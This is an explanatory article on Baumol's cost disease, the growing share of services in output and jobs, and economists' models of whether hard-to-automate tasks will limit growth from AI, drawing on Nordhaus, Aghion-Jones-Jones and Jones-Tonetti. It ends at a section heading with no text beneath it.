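# The rising share of services as a limit on AI-driven economic growth

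## Why do services take a growing share of output and jobs?

As countries grow richer, services such as health care, schooling, finance, retailing and government take a larger share of spending and jobs. Productivity, or output per hour of work, has risen slowly in many of these services. Some economists infer that the same pattern will limit growth from artificial intelligence (AI), because total output will come to depend on the work AI cannot yet do, however productive it makes other work. Whether that follows depends a good deal on why services' share has grown. Services may have become relatively more expensive, people may want more of them as they get richer, or firms may now buy services from other companies that their own staff used to provide.

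### The shift in figures

Economists usually track the shift through nominal shares, meaning each sector's share of output at current prices rather than of the quantity produced. In the United States, private services rose from 47.8% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1947 to 61.2% in 1987 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2005), and reached 72.9% by the second quarter of 2026. The 2026 figure is private services output divided by the combined output of private industries and government. Private services produced $23.8 trillion at an annual rate, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Value Added by Industry*, which republishes the bureau's accounts. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis puts all private industries at $29.1 trillion, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* puts government at $3.5 trillion.

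These shares exclude government. If government is counted as a service, the services share rose from 60.3% in 1947 to 83.7% in 2026. Private services account for all of that rise, since government's share peaked at slightly more than 15% in the early 1970s and is now 10.8%. The share of goods production (farming, mining, construction and manufacturing) fell from 39.8% to 16.3%.

Services did not grow evenly. Up to 1987, finance, insurance and real estate gained the most, adding 7.3 percentage points to their share of GDP. Professional and business services, which range from law and engineering to cleaning and security, grew from 3.7% of GDP in 1947 to about 13% in 2025, when they amounted to $4.0 trillion in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series. Private education, health care and social assistance rose from 1.9% to 8.7%, on the Bureau's latest figure. Services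 that move goods to buyers (wholesale and retail trade, transport, utilities) fell from 23.1% to 19.2% of GDP between 1947 and 1987.

Jobs shifted even further toward services. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employees on nonfarm payrolls by major industry sector, 1961 to date* (2011) shows that services, including government, accounted for 35.5 million of 54.1 million nonfarm jobs in 1961, or 65.5%. The bureau's figures for 2025 put the share at 86.5%. Total nonfarm employment almost tripled over those years, while manufacturing jobs fell from 15.0 million to 12.6 million. Jobs in private education and health care grew ninefold, from 3.0 million to 27.3 million.

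The share of services has also grown in other countries. Şen (2020), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector, Baumol's Cost Disease*, reports that services made up about 80% of the American and British economies in 2019, with similar shares in other developed countries. The International Labour Organization estimates that services employed about a third of the world's workers in the early 1990s and about half three decades later, with much of the shift coming from farming.

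### Baumol's mechanism

The argument about AI comes from a model by the American economist William Baumol. His *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) distinguishes activities by the role labour plays in them. The buyer of an air conditioner does not care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can cut those hours year after year. In teaching or live music, the labour is more or less the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labour, and audiences do not want it played faster. Baumol therefore split the economy into a progressive sector, where productivity rises steadily, and a stagnant one, where it barely rises.

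Wages in the two sectors tend to rise together because workers can change jobs. A school that wants to keep its teachers has to raise their pay roughly in step with pay elsewhere, whether or not they teach more pupils. If productivity and wages in the progressive sector both rise 2% a year, the labour cost of each unit produced there stays flat. In the stagnant sector, the same pay rise has no productivity gain to offset it, so unit costs rise 2% a year without limit. In Baumol's model, the ratio of the two sectors' unit costs depends only on the ratio of their productivities, not on how fast wages grow.

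The model leaves open how spending responds to the rising price of stagnant services. If buyers cut their purchases in proportion to the price rise, each sector's share of spending stays the same, and the quantity of services shrinks relative to goods. Some stagnant activities have nearly disappeared in this way; Baumol's examples include hand-made pottery and the running of large, stately houses. If buyers instead keep the old proportions of goods and services, more and more workers have to move into the stagnant sector, because each unit of goods needs ever less labour and each unit of services needs as much as before. Growth then slows towards zero. Baumol showed that if productivity rises at a rate r in the progressive sector and not at all in the stagnant one, total output grows at r / (1 + Ke^(rt)), where t is time and K is the initial ratio of stagnant to progressive employment.

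Economists call this combination the cost disease, or Baumol effect. Sectors with slow productivity growth become relatively more expensive and, when demand is insensitive to price, take a growing share of spending and jobs. Their growing share depends mostly on that insensitivity.

### A worked example

Economists measure that sensitivity with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is how readily buyers or producers replace one good or task with another as relative prices change. When σ is 0, they buy or use them in fixed proportions whatever the price. When σ is 1, they adjust quantities just enough to keep spending shares constant. Spending shifts towards whatever becomes relatively more expensive when σ is below 1, and towards whatever becomes relatively cheaper when it is above 1.

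In a simple example, an economy has two sectors, goods and services, which use only labour and start with equal spending. Productivity grows 5% a year in goods and not at all in services. After 50 years, a goods worker produces 11.5 times as much as at the start, so the price of goods relative to services has fallen to 1/11.5 of its starting level. If the elasticity of substitution σ between goods and services is constant, the ratio of goods to services spending is 11.5 to the power (σ − 1). Jobs divide in the same ratio as spending because labour is the only cost and everyone earns the same wage. Total growth is the average of the two sectors' growth rates, weighted by their current shares of spending, so it starts at 2.5% a year whatever the value of σ.

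| σ | Services' share of spending and jobs after 50 years | Growth in year 50 | Total output, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0.4% | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 77% | 1.1% | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 50% | 2.5% | 3.4 times |
| 2 | 8% | 4.6% | 6.2 times |

All four rows assume the same technology and differ only in buyers' willingness to substitute, which determines whether growth nearly stops or nearly doubles. At σ = 0, total output also has a ceiling of twice its starting level. Even if goods needed no labour, the economy could only move every worker into services, which would double the output of services and, with fixed proportions, double total output. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is four times the starting level, and at σ = 1 and above there is no ceiling.

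The claim that stagnant work will limit growth from AI therefore depends largely on σ being low. The long rise of services resembles the first two rows less than it seems to, which weakens it as evidence for a low σ.

### Richer buyers and contracted-out work

Baumol argued that the stagnant sector also keeps its place in the economy if demand for it is income elastic, meaning that people spend a larger fraction of their money on it as they get richer. He thought this was true of higher education and retailing. A household whose income doubles will not eat twice as much, but it may well spend more than twice as much on medical care, tuition and travel, even if their prices stay the same.

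A third cause is outsourcing. When a manufacturer closes its own canteen or computer department and hires a contractor, statisticians start recording the work as a service, even though the same people may still be doing it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis linked the rise in professional and business services between 1977 and 1987 to outsourcing, which spread as firms restructured after the recessions of the early 1980s. The bureau also attributes the fast growth of education and health care between 1957 and 1977 partly to federal programmes.

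The bureau's figures show that rising relative prices alone cannot explain the growing share of services. Between 1947 and 1987, the prices of private services rose 4.2% a year and those of goods 3.3%, as the cost disease predicts. But the quantity of services also grew faster, at 4.0% a year against 3.1% for goods. In health care, education and social assistance, both prices and quantities grew faster than the economy's average. A rise in the relative price of services leaves their relative quantity unchanged at σ = 0 and reduces it at any higher value. Something else, such as income, contracting out or policy, must have increased the relative quantity of services.

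The price and quantity of services each grew 0.9 percentage points a year faster than those of goods, so spending on services grew about 1.8 points faster. How much of that gap is due to higher prices depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between goods and services. If σ is 0, prices account for half of the gap. If σ is 0.5, they account for only a quarter, because buyers offset part of the price rise by buying fewer services than they otherwise would, and other forces must have been stronger to produce the same totals. If σ is 1, prices account for none of it. All three values fit the totals equally well, so economists need other evidence, such as differences in what rich and poor households buy, to choose between them.

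Estimates differ on how much of the shift to services comes from rising income and how much from changes in relative prices. Timo Boppart estimated in 2014 that the two contributed about equally to the shift from goods to services in American consumption since the Second World War. *Structural Change With Long-Run Income and Price Effects* (Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, 2021) used household data from the United States and India and postwar data for 39 countries, and attributes most of the movement between sectors within countries to income. Both studies put σ below 1 for the broad sectors they examined, so the cost disease persists under either estimate.

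Income effects weaken the inference from past to future. A large productivity gain from AI in some kinds of work would change relative prices, and the response would depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution. The more of the historical shift to services income explains, the less we can infer about σ from it. Income effects can also slow growth if people keep choosing services with stagnant productivity as they get richer. But that drag depends on what people want to buy next and whether productivity in those things stays stagnant, so extrapolating the services share is a poor way to predict it.

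### Stagnant services and progressive ones

The argument also tends to treat "services" and "stagnant" as the same thing. Şen compared labour productivity in eleven service industries across countries from 1970 to 2007 and found almost no growth in hotels and restaurants alongside very fast growth in post and telecommunications. Wholesale and retail trade, transport, and finance also beat the average for services in at least four-fifths of the countries. (That average is lower than the one for the whole economy, so an industry can clear Şen's bar and still be stagnant by the stricter standard of the economy's average.)

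Retail trade's share of American GDP fell from 9.4% in 1947 to 7.4% in 1987, contrary to Baumol's expectation that retailing, which he classed as stagnant, would absorb an ever larger part of society's resources. He knew about the gains from self-service and supermarkets but thought such gains could not continue. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, retailers lost 118,000 jobs from 2015 to 2025, while private health care and social assistance, the sector that includes most nursing, gained 4.7 million. The information industries, which include telecommunications, increased their share of GDP between 1947 and 1987, while their output grew 5.3% a year and their prices rose more slowly than average.

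In most of the countries Şen studied, the faster-growing services made up a steady 25% to 33% of the economy. If σ were uniformly low, their share should have shrunk as they became cheaper. Şen concludes that buyers, many of them firms, substitute these services fairly readily for other things, and that the cost disease will therefore slow growth less in future than it has so far. This conclusion depends on a calibrated model and a particular grouping of industries, but it shows that σ can vary considerably within services, which a single value for "goods and services" does not capture.

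Measurement problems add further doubt, and they are worst in the industries that matter most here. Statisticians can count patients treated or pupils taught, but people mostly value the quality of the treatment or teaching, and market prices give little guidance on quality where the state sets the fee or charges nothing. National accounts mostly value government output at its cost of production, which almost rules out measured productivity growth. The historical figures are also weak because, for most service industries before 1977, the Bureau of Economic Analysis had to use a single price index for each industry or extrapolate from quantity indicators.

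Economists who accept Baumol's logic still disagree about where it applies. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* reports a poll in which 59% of a panel of American economists agreed that rising productivity in manufacturing pushes up the cost of labour-intensive services such as education and health care. David Cutler, a health economist at Harvard, answered "uncertain" because, he said, health care has had a lot of technological change.

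If Cutler is right, the accounts misstate prices and quantities but not nominal shares. Suppose the charge for treating a heart attack rises 4% a year while the treatment gets 3% better. Accounts that miss the improvement record inflation of 4% instead of about 1%, and no gain in output per patient instead of 3%. The hospital's share of spending is the same either way. Similar errors across the whole economy could weaken the price explanation, because the measured gap in price growth between services and goods is small. If statisticians had missed 0.9 percentage points a year more quality improvement in services than in goods between 1947 and 1987, the true relative price of services would not have risen.

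## Has the shift to services slowed growth, and is growth now speeding up?

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, tested whether Baumol's mechanism had slowed American growth and later tested whether computing was about to speed it up.

For the first test, Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases*, used data on 67 American industries from 1948 to 2001. This detail let him sort industries by their measured productivity growth rather than assume that services were stagnant and goods progressive. He then checked Baumol's predictions one at a time.

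As Baumol expected, stagnant industries became relatively more expensive. Their real output also fell relative to that of other industries. This means buyers cut back as prices rose, so the elasticity of substitution σ cannot be zero. Progressive industries tended to add jobs and hours more slowly than stagnant ones, but only outside manufacturing.

The evidence was weaker for nominal shares, which are what determine the drag on growth. Stagnant industries tended to take a growing share of output at current prices, but the relationship was only marginally significant. It should have been stronger if σ were far below 1, although changes in income and outsourcing could have obscured it.

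Nordhaus nevertheless found that shifts between industries had lowered aggregate productivity growth by slightly more than half a percentage point a year. If productivity grows 3% a year in progressive industries and 0.5% in stagnant ones, every 10 percentage points of spending that move from the first group to the second take 0.25 points off total growth, even if no industry slows down. Without a drag of half a point a year, output would have been about 30% higher after 53 years.

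### Later estimates

David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi reached a smaller estimate in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). Economists often estimate what an industry's productivity gain adds to the whole economy by multiplying the gain by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. This works for small changes, but over decades the shares change, and when σ is low they shift away from the industries that improve fastest. Baqaee and Farhi estimated that this shift reduced cumulative US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points, or at most 0.3 points a year.

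Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson studied a different drag on growth in *Bottlenecks* (2024). In their account, an industry's innovation depends on its suppliers' innovation, so a carmaker with excellent software still has to wait for better batteries. They found that productivity grew more slowly in industries whose suppliers improved at very uneven rates. By their estimate, American manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if innovation had stayed as even across industries as it was between 1977 and 1987. This effect slows growth within industries, whereas Nordhaus measured the effect of spending moving between them, so the two estimates cannot simply be compared or added. The *Bottlenecks* result is more worrying for AI than Nordhaus's because AI's progress has been very uneven.

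Other economists expect the drag to fade. Georg Duernecker, Berthold Herrendorf and Ákos Valentinyi, in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (2024), separated services with fast productivity growth ("progressive") from those with slow growth ("stagnant"). Buyers do not readily substitute goods for services, but they do substitute one group of services for the other. As stagnant services become more expensive, some spending moves to progressive services, which keeps the stagnant ones from taking over the economy. The projection assumes that past productivity trends continue, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if AI suddenly opened a gap in productivity growth between services.

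*Revisiting Baumol's Disease* reviews another objection, based on services that firms buy as inputs. Even slow productivity growth at an accounting firm lowers its clients' costs, on top of any gains the clients make themselves. So a shift of jobs into such firms need not slow total growth and can even raise it. The objection is weaker for health care and schooling, which mostly go straight to households.

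Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth, of the Brookings Institution, went further in 2003, declaring that Baumol's disease "has been cured". Their evidence was that labour productivity in American services had grown about as fast as in the whole economy since 1995, helped by investment in information technology. But labour productivity growth in American business then fell from about 3% a year in the decade to 2005 to about half that in the following 15 years. Manufacturing also slowed sharply, so this was not purely a services problem, and the slowdown does not show that Triplett and Bosworth had misread the late 1990s. However, they had treated less than a decade of good figures as a permanent change, and anyone reading the productivity figures for 2026 could easily make the same mistake.

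### Baumol's cost euphoria

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, considered whether progress in computing and AI could instead make economic growth accelerate sharply. He called this a "singularity" and set the threshold at growth of 20% a year, though most of the debate uses 30% as the threshold for explosive growth. The cost of a standard computation had fallen by about 53% a year since 1940, but he argued that this does not necessarily mean faster total growth. People need things other than information, such as food, and production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace these other things.

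Substitution can happen among the goods that people buy or among the inputs that firms use. Among goods, Baumol's mechanism runs in reverse if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1. Falling prices then shift spending towards the fastest-improving products, which raises total growth. Nordhaus called this "Baumol's cost euphoria". Even then, total growth can approach the growth rate of the information sector but never exceed it.

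It can also be slow. In one of his examples, computers make up 2% of consumption, their relative price falls 10% a year and σ is 1.25. After a decade their share has risen only to 2.6%, which adds about 0.06 percentage points to annual growth.

To look for cost euphoria, Nordhaus compared changes in price and spending across as many as 89 categories of American consumption, starting in 1929. If σ is below 1, categories whose relative price falls should lose spending share, and on the whole they did. His pooled estimate across periods implies a σ of about 0.8, and his estimate for 1929 to 2012 implies about 0.56. For the most recent period, from 1990, the implied σ is above 1, at about 1.17, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out 1. The evidence from information technology was also inconclusive. Prices fell in all six categories he examined, while spending shares rose in three and fell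 in three.

Nordhaus concluded that changing shares of consumer spending had slowed consumption growth, but only by about 0.1 percentage points a year. For a group of well-measured products, the drag was 0.098 points with petrol included and 0.015 without it. Both figures are well below his earlier estimate of half a point, partly because they measure what consumers buy rather than what industries produce. Such a small drag is weak evidence for either a tight limit on growth or an imminent boom.

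### How growth could accelerate without limit

Substitution among inputs can have a larger effect on growth. In Nordhaus's second model, firms produce a single good with labour and "information capital" (such as computers and software), whose quality improves at a constant rate h. Here σ measures how readily firms replace labour with that capital.

If σ is below 1, labour becomes the scarce input, the capital share falls towards zero and growth in output per person eventually stops. If σ is exactly 1, growth is steady. For example, with a capital share of one third and h at 10%, output grows 5% a year.

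If σ is above 1, the capital share rises towards 100% and labour stops being a constraint. Output then depends only on the amount and quality of capital, and the economy can produce more capital by saving part of its output. If s is the saving rate, Y output and K capital, the growth rate becomes

growth = h + s × (Y/K)

Better technology keeps raising output per unit of capital (Y/K), so the growth rate keeps rising. Nordhaus simulated this with constant labour, h at 10% and σ at 1.25, and the growth rate exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Workers' share of income fell towards zero, but total income grew so fast that wages were rising by 200% a year by year 80.

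### The six tests

Nordhaus derived six signs that such an acceleration should produce and looked for them in American data. In the 2015 version of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, he rejected four of them. He changed the list in a 2017 revision and kept the revised list in his 2021 article. The table gives the results from 2015 and 2017.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | 2015 | 2017 |
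|---|---|---|
| σ between labour and capital is above 1 | Not on the list | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | No | No |
| Capital share of income rises | Yes | Yes |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | No |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Yes | Yes |
| Prices of capital goods fall ever faster | No | Dropped |
| Wage growth rises | No | Dropped |
| Productivity accelerates outside information technology, revealing gains that statistics miss | Not on the list | No |

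The first test is the most central to the theory, but its results were the least conclusive. Nordhaus found that estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital cluster around 1 and cannot be reliably distinguished from it. Evidence on information capital alone suggested a value above 1, though perhaps not for equipment since 2000.

The two positive trends were slow. The capital share had risen about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when the capital share passes 80%, which the United States would reach around 2100, give or take 20 years, at the observed pace. Information capital was further behind. Software, for instance, had grown from almost nothing in 1960 to 1.6% of private capital in 2012, and Nordhaus estimated that information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

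The slow fall in the ratio of capital to output is not clear evidence against a singularity, although Nordhaus counted it as such. In his own model, output per unit of capital eventually rises rapidly, so the ratio falls unless statisticians adjust capital for quality, and even the adjusted ratio levels off. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates several of his tests every month, omits this one because its direction is ambiguous.

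Nordhaus's case against large measurement errors also has a weakness. Businesses buy most information technology, and any unrecorded improvement in it should show up as higher productivity in what they sell. Consumers' purchases of information technology were only about 2.5% of GDP. In the 2015 paper, Nordhaus calculated that if statisticians understated productivity growth in those consumer products by 10% a year, which he considered an upper bound, they would understate total growth by 0.025 percentage points. But 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points, ten times as much. An error of that size would account for a noticeable part of the slowdown after 2005, though it is far smaller than the acceleration that a singularity requires.

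### The signs in 2026

Productivity growth has recovered from its weakest years but remains within its historical range. Output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, November 2026). That is at the low end of the past two years' range and well below the pace of the late 1990s. As of July 2026, Stanford's tracker rated both labour productivity and TFP growth as "neutral" evidence.

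The labour share has moved more. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That put 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. Even if all other income counted as capital income and its share kept rising at Nordhaus's 0.47 percentage points a year, it would take more than 60 years to reach 80%.

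A falling labour share is what Nordhaus's model predicts if machines are replacing workers easily, but several other things can cause it:

- Income that does not go to employees includes rents on housing, the earnings of the self-employed and the profits of firms with little competition.
- It also includes depreciation, which rises when companies buy equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete quickly, as AI chips do.
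- Gross domestic income includes taxes on production and imports, so higher tariffs can reduce labour's share without any automation.

Nordhaus's own data are a further reason for doubt. In his model, if firms pay labour and capital what each adds to output, the capital share is proportional to the quality-adjusted capital-output ratio raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. With σ above 1, the share and the ratio must rise together. But he found that the share rose while the ratio for all private capital fell slightly. Information capital grew faster than output, but it was probably too small a part of the total to explain the difference. Something other than easy substitution must have contributed to the rise in the capital share before 2015, and it may still be raising the share.

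Stanford's tracker rates the capital share as "strong" evidence of a transformation, along with the share of software and research in business capital. But the tracker compares recent figures with their 2010 level, not with the earlier trend, so an indicator that was rising steadily long before modern AI can get the top rating just by continuing to rise. The tracker rates four of the other ten indicators as mild evidence and six as neutral, and the lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

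### Testing for a break with past data

Nordhaus's data end between 2012 and 2015, before today's AI systems existed. Commenters in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that he had used a small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about technological change. More data of the same kind would only partly help, because σ describes the technologies in use at the time, and Nordhaus saw no reason for σ to stay constant. He pointed out that labour productivity doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but rises without limit when it needs none. Data from aircraft with one or two pilots would not reveal that last change.

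His projections also extend the capital share in a straight line, whereas the process he was testing for accelerates. The tests are therefore much better at showing whether an acceleration has begun than at predicting when a future one would begin. They are fairly clear that none has begun, since nothing in the productivity figures up to late 2026 resembles the start of growth at 20% a year.

Past estimates of Baumol's drag are also hard to project into the future. If σ is 0.8 and productivity grows 2.5 percentage points a year faster in progressive industries than in stagnant ones, the ratio of stagnant to progressive spending takes about 140 years to double. If AI widened the gap to 25 points, the ratio would double in about 14 years. Growth would be very fast at first, while progressive industries still had a large share of spending. But spending would shift ten times as quickly as before,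 and each percentage point that shifted would reduce growth by ten times as much, so the drag would initially build up about a hundred times as quickly.

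## How could hard-to-automate work hold back growth from AI?

Estimates of Baumol's drag assign each industry a single rate of productivity growth. But within an industry, firms can automate some work long before the rest. A hospital can use software to read scans and draft letters long before any machine can turn a patient in bed. Many models of AI and growth therefore divide production into tasks, each done by people or machines. In these models, the tasks that machines cannot do limit growth.

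Hard-to-automate tasks are not the same as services. Bookkeeping is a service, and software already does much of it. Rewiring an old building is construction, which counts as goods production, yet it may still need an electrician decades from now. A country could get 84% of its output from services and have very little work that machines cannot do.

Economists use the term "weak link", or "bottleneck", for an essential task that improves slowly. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but he says someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones also co-authored two models of how weak links affect growth.

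### The race between automation and falling prices

The earlier model, from Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (drafted in 2017 and published in 2019), treats total output as a combination of many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1 between them. Labour performs each task until firms automate it, and capital performs it from then on.

Two forces then act on the capital share. Automating more tasks raises it, because machines earn the income from a larger part of production. But as the economy accumulates machines, the things they produce become relatively cheaper and, with σ below 1, take a smaller share of spending, so the capital share falls. If β is the fraction of tasks that firms have automated, K is capital and L is labour, then

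capital income / labour income = (β/(1 − β))^(1/σ) ÷ (K/L)^((1 − σ)/σ)

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5 and the economy has four units of capital for each unit of labour. With half of all tasks automated, capital earns a quarter as much as labour, or 20% of total income. If firms go on to automate two-thirds of tasks, the capital share rises to 50%. If capital per worker also quadruples, Baumol's mechanism, applied to tasks instead of industries, brings the share back down to 20%.

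The two forces can balance. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The automated fraction approaches 100%, yet capital's share of income levels off at around one third, leaving two-thirds for labour. Labour's share holds up because the ever fewer tasks people do are essential and expensive compared with the automated ones.

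In this economy, with σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes output grow at a steady 2% a year in the long run. Half of that growth comes from concentrating the same workers on fewer tasks, and half from having fewer weak links.

The figure of one third depends on the numbers used in the simulation. At σ = 0.5, the long-run capital share equals annual output divided by the capital stock, so it is one third when capital is worth three years of output. The result also requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. If machines keep getting better at tasks they already do, the capital share, the growth rate, or both will generally rise over time.

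### When the limit gives way

The balance fails if automation is fast enough relative to investment. Suppose σ is 0.5, the economy invests 21% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year. If firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks a year, output grows 2% a year and capital settles at three times output, which gives the capital share of one third. Faster automation raises growth, so capital settles at a lower multiple of output. Once firms automate more than 8% of the remaining tasks a year, machines become the scarce input instead of people. The capital share then rises toward 100%, and growth settles at 16% a year, the fastest rate that this level of investment can support.

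If machines can do every task in producing goods and services, labour no longer limits growth and the growth rate keeps rising, as in Nordhaus's model with σ above 1.

Fully automating research has an even stronger effect. New ideas raise output, higher output pays for more machines, and the machines produce more ideas. In the equations, income becomes infinite within a finite time. No real economy could do that, but growth could become explosive well before the equations stopped being realistic.

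With σ below 1, both results require machines to take over every task. If people still have to do even a small fixed fraction of tasks, growth rates do not explode. Automating part of research just once raises the level of output but, under the usual assumptions, leaves long-run growth unchanged. Automating more of it every year does raise long-run growth, because the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

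### What infinite productivity would add

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) contains the later model. Its 29 March draft includes a thought experiment. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive overnight at some tasks, which account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. How much does total output rise?

With σ below 1, total output Y satisfies

Y^(−(1 − σ)/σ) = term for AI's tasks + term for all other tasks

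Each term is a constant multiplied by the output of that group of tasks, raised to the same negative power as Y. Under perfect competition, the first term makes up a fraction s of the sum, and the second makes up the rest. When AI's output becomes infinite, the first term falls to zero, because infinity raised to a negative power is zero. The sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old value, and solving for Y gives

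new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so infinitely productive software would make the economy about 2% richer. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti start from labour's two-thirds of GDP and assume that AI takes over half of it, which makes s one third. At σ = 0.3, the value they use for most of their results, output rises 19%. (Their draft prints the ratio as 1.18, but the formula gives 1.19.)

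The same 19% appears for a different case in Jones's essay in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the journal's managing editor, describes the calculation, in which AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% for that case if σ is 0.2 and 35% if σ is 0.3.

The 19% gain depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else changes. When AI takes over a third of the economy's work, the people who did that work are still available, but the formula leaves out anything they could do instead. Suppose labour is the only input and these workers all move to the remaining tasks. Those tasks then have 1/(1 − s) times as many workers, which multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − s). The exponent rises from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ), and the gain rises from 19% to 78%.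 The ceilings in the earlier example of goods and services come from this second version of the formula.

| σ | Software (2% of costs), workers stay put | Cognitive work (one third), workers stay put | Cognitive work (one third), workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 406% |

Spread over 20 years, a gain of 19% adds about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, while a gain of 78% adds about 2.9. The higher figure is too optimistic if displaced workers are less productive in their new jobs, such as accountants who become electricians, or if the remaining tasks also need buildings and equipment that are in short supply. But the lower figure is based on a third of the economy's inputs sitting idle, which is hard to believe over two decades. Even the gains in the last column are finite, so weak links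 still limit output, though less than Jones and Tonetti's calculation suggests.

### How low is σ?

In these models, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti start from studies of how readily firms substitute capital for labour, rather than estimating σ directly. When wages rise, a firm can both spend less on labour-intensive tasks and automate some of them. The studies measure these two responses together, so their estimates should be higher than σ.

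One survey of this research found an average σ of 0.3, and two recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7, but Nordhaus had found that estimates clustered around 1. Even if the lower estimates are right and σ is at most 0.7, it could still be either 0.3 or 0.5. Automating cognitive work would produce a gain of 19% if σ is 0.3 and 50% if it is 0.5.

Their other evidence is the share of American private business income that goes to the owners of computers and other information technology. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom, then fell to 3.0% even though computing power kept growing enormously. If computers could readily replace other inputs, this share should have risen as computers became cheaper.

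This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it does not show how far below. In a task model, the share also depends on how quickly people find new uses for computers. New uses outweighed falling prices for several years in the 1990s, and the same could happen with AI. The data come from a 2024 release, so they do not cover the most recent investment in AI.

### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also used their model to estimate how much automation has contributed to past growth. Firms automate a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later because the machine keeps improving, while the worker mostly does not. They suggest that a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than a graduate was in 1950.

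Their March draft reports that total factor productivity (TFP) in American private business grew 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. It estimates that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Capital received about 35% of income over the period, and 35% of 3.6 is about 1.3 points, which is enough to account for all the growth in TFP.

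Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the later TFP growth would have disappeared, because those tasks would have shrunk to a negligible part of the economy as they became cheaper. In their draft of 15 January, they estimated the loss at essentially all TFP growth and the machines' lead at 5 points or more.

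The 87% comes from an accounting calculation, which assumes that inventors would have improved the old machines just as quickly even if there had been no new tasks to automate. Still, it suggests that AI's effect on growth will depend more on how many new tasks it can take over than on how much better it gets at the tasks it already does.

### Simulations of future growth

For the future, Jones and Tonetti let automation and invention reinforce each other. Research uses part of the economy's output, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The March draft has two main scenarios:

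- If automation continues as it has in private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The January draft gave a gain of 19% by the same year.
- If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

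Projected growth in the second scenario has risen since March. In slides for a talk on 1 May 2026, Jones calls the scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere" and shows growth reaching 13.0%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post from July, puts the 13% growth in 2040 and σ at 0.2, which is lower than in the March draft.

Jones and Tonetti also varied the fraction of tasks that machines can never do. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve, but if machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the scenario based on past patterns, growth is indistinguishable between these two cases for the first 75 years, so decades of steady growth would not show whether some tasks will always need people.

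The long-run results are also very sensitive to the inputs. They depend on a number, Φ, that measures how strongly progress feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / initial growth rate

The automation rate is the percentage of remaining tasks that firms automate each year. Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1 and population grows 1% a year, long-run growth is Φ/(1 − Φ) percent a year.

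Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 0.95 if past patterns continue, which implies growth of 19% a year in the very long run. They put it at about 2 if the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 in the approximate formula increases the 0.95 to about 1.3, so growth would eventually explode even if automation went no faster than in the past.

### Where the automation rates came from

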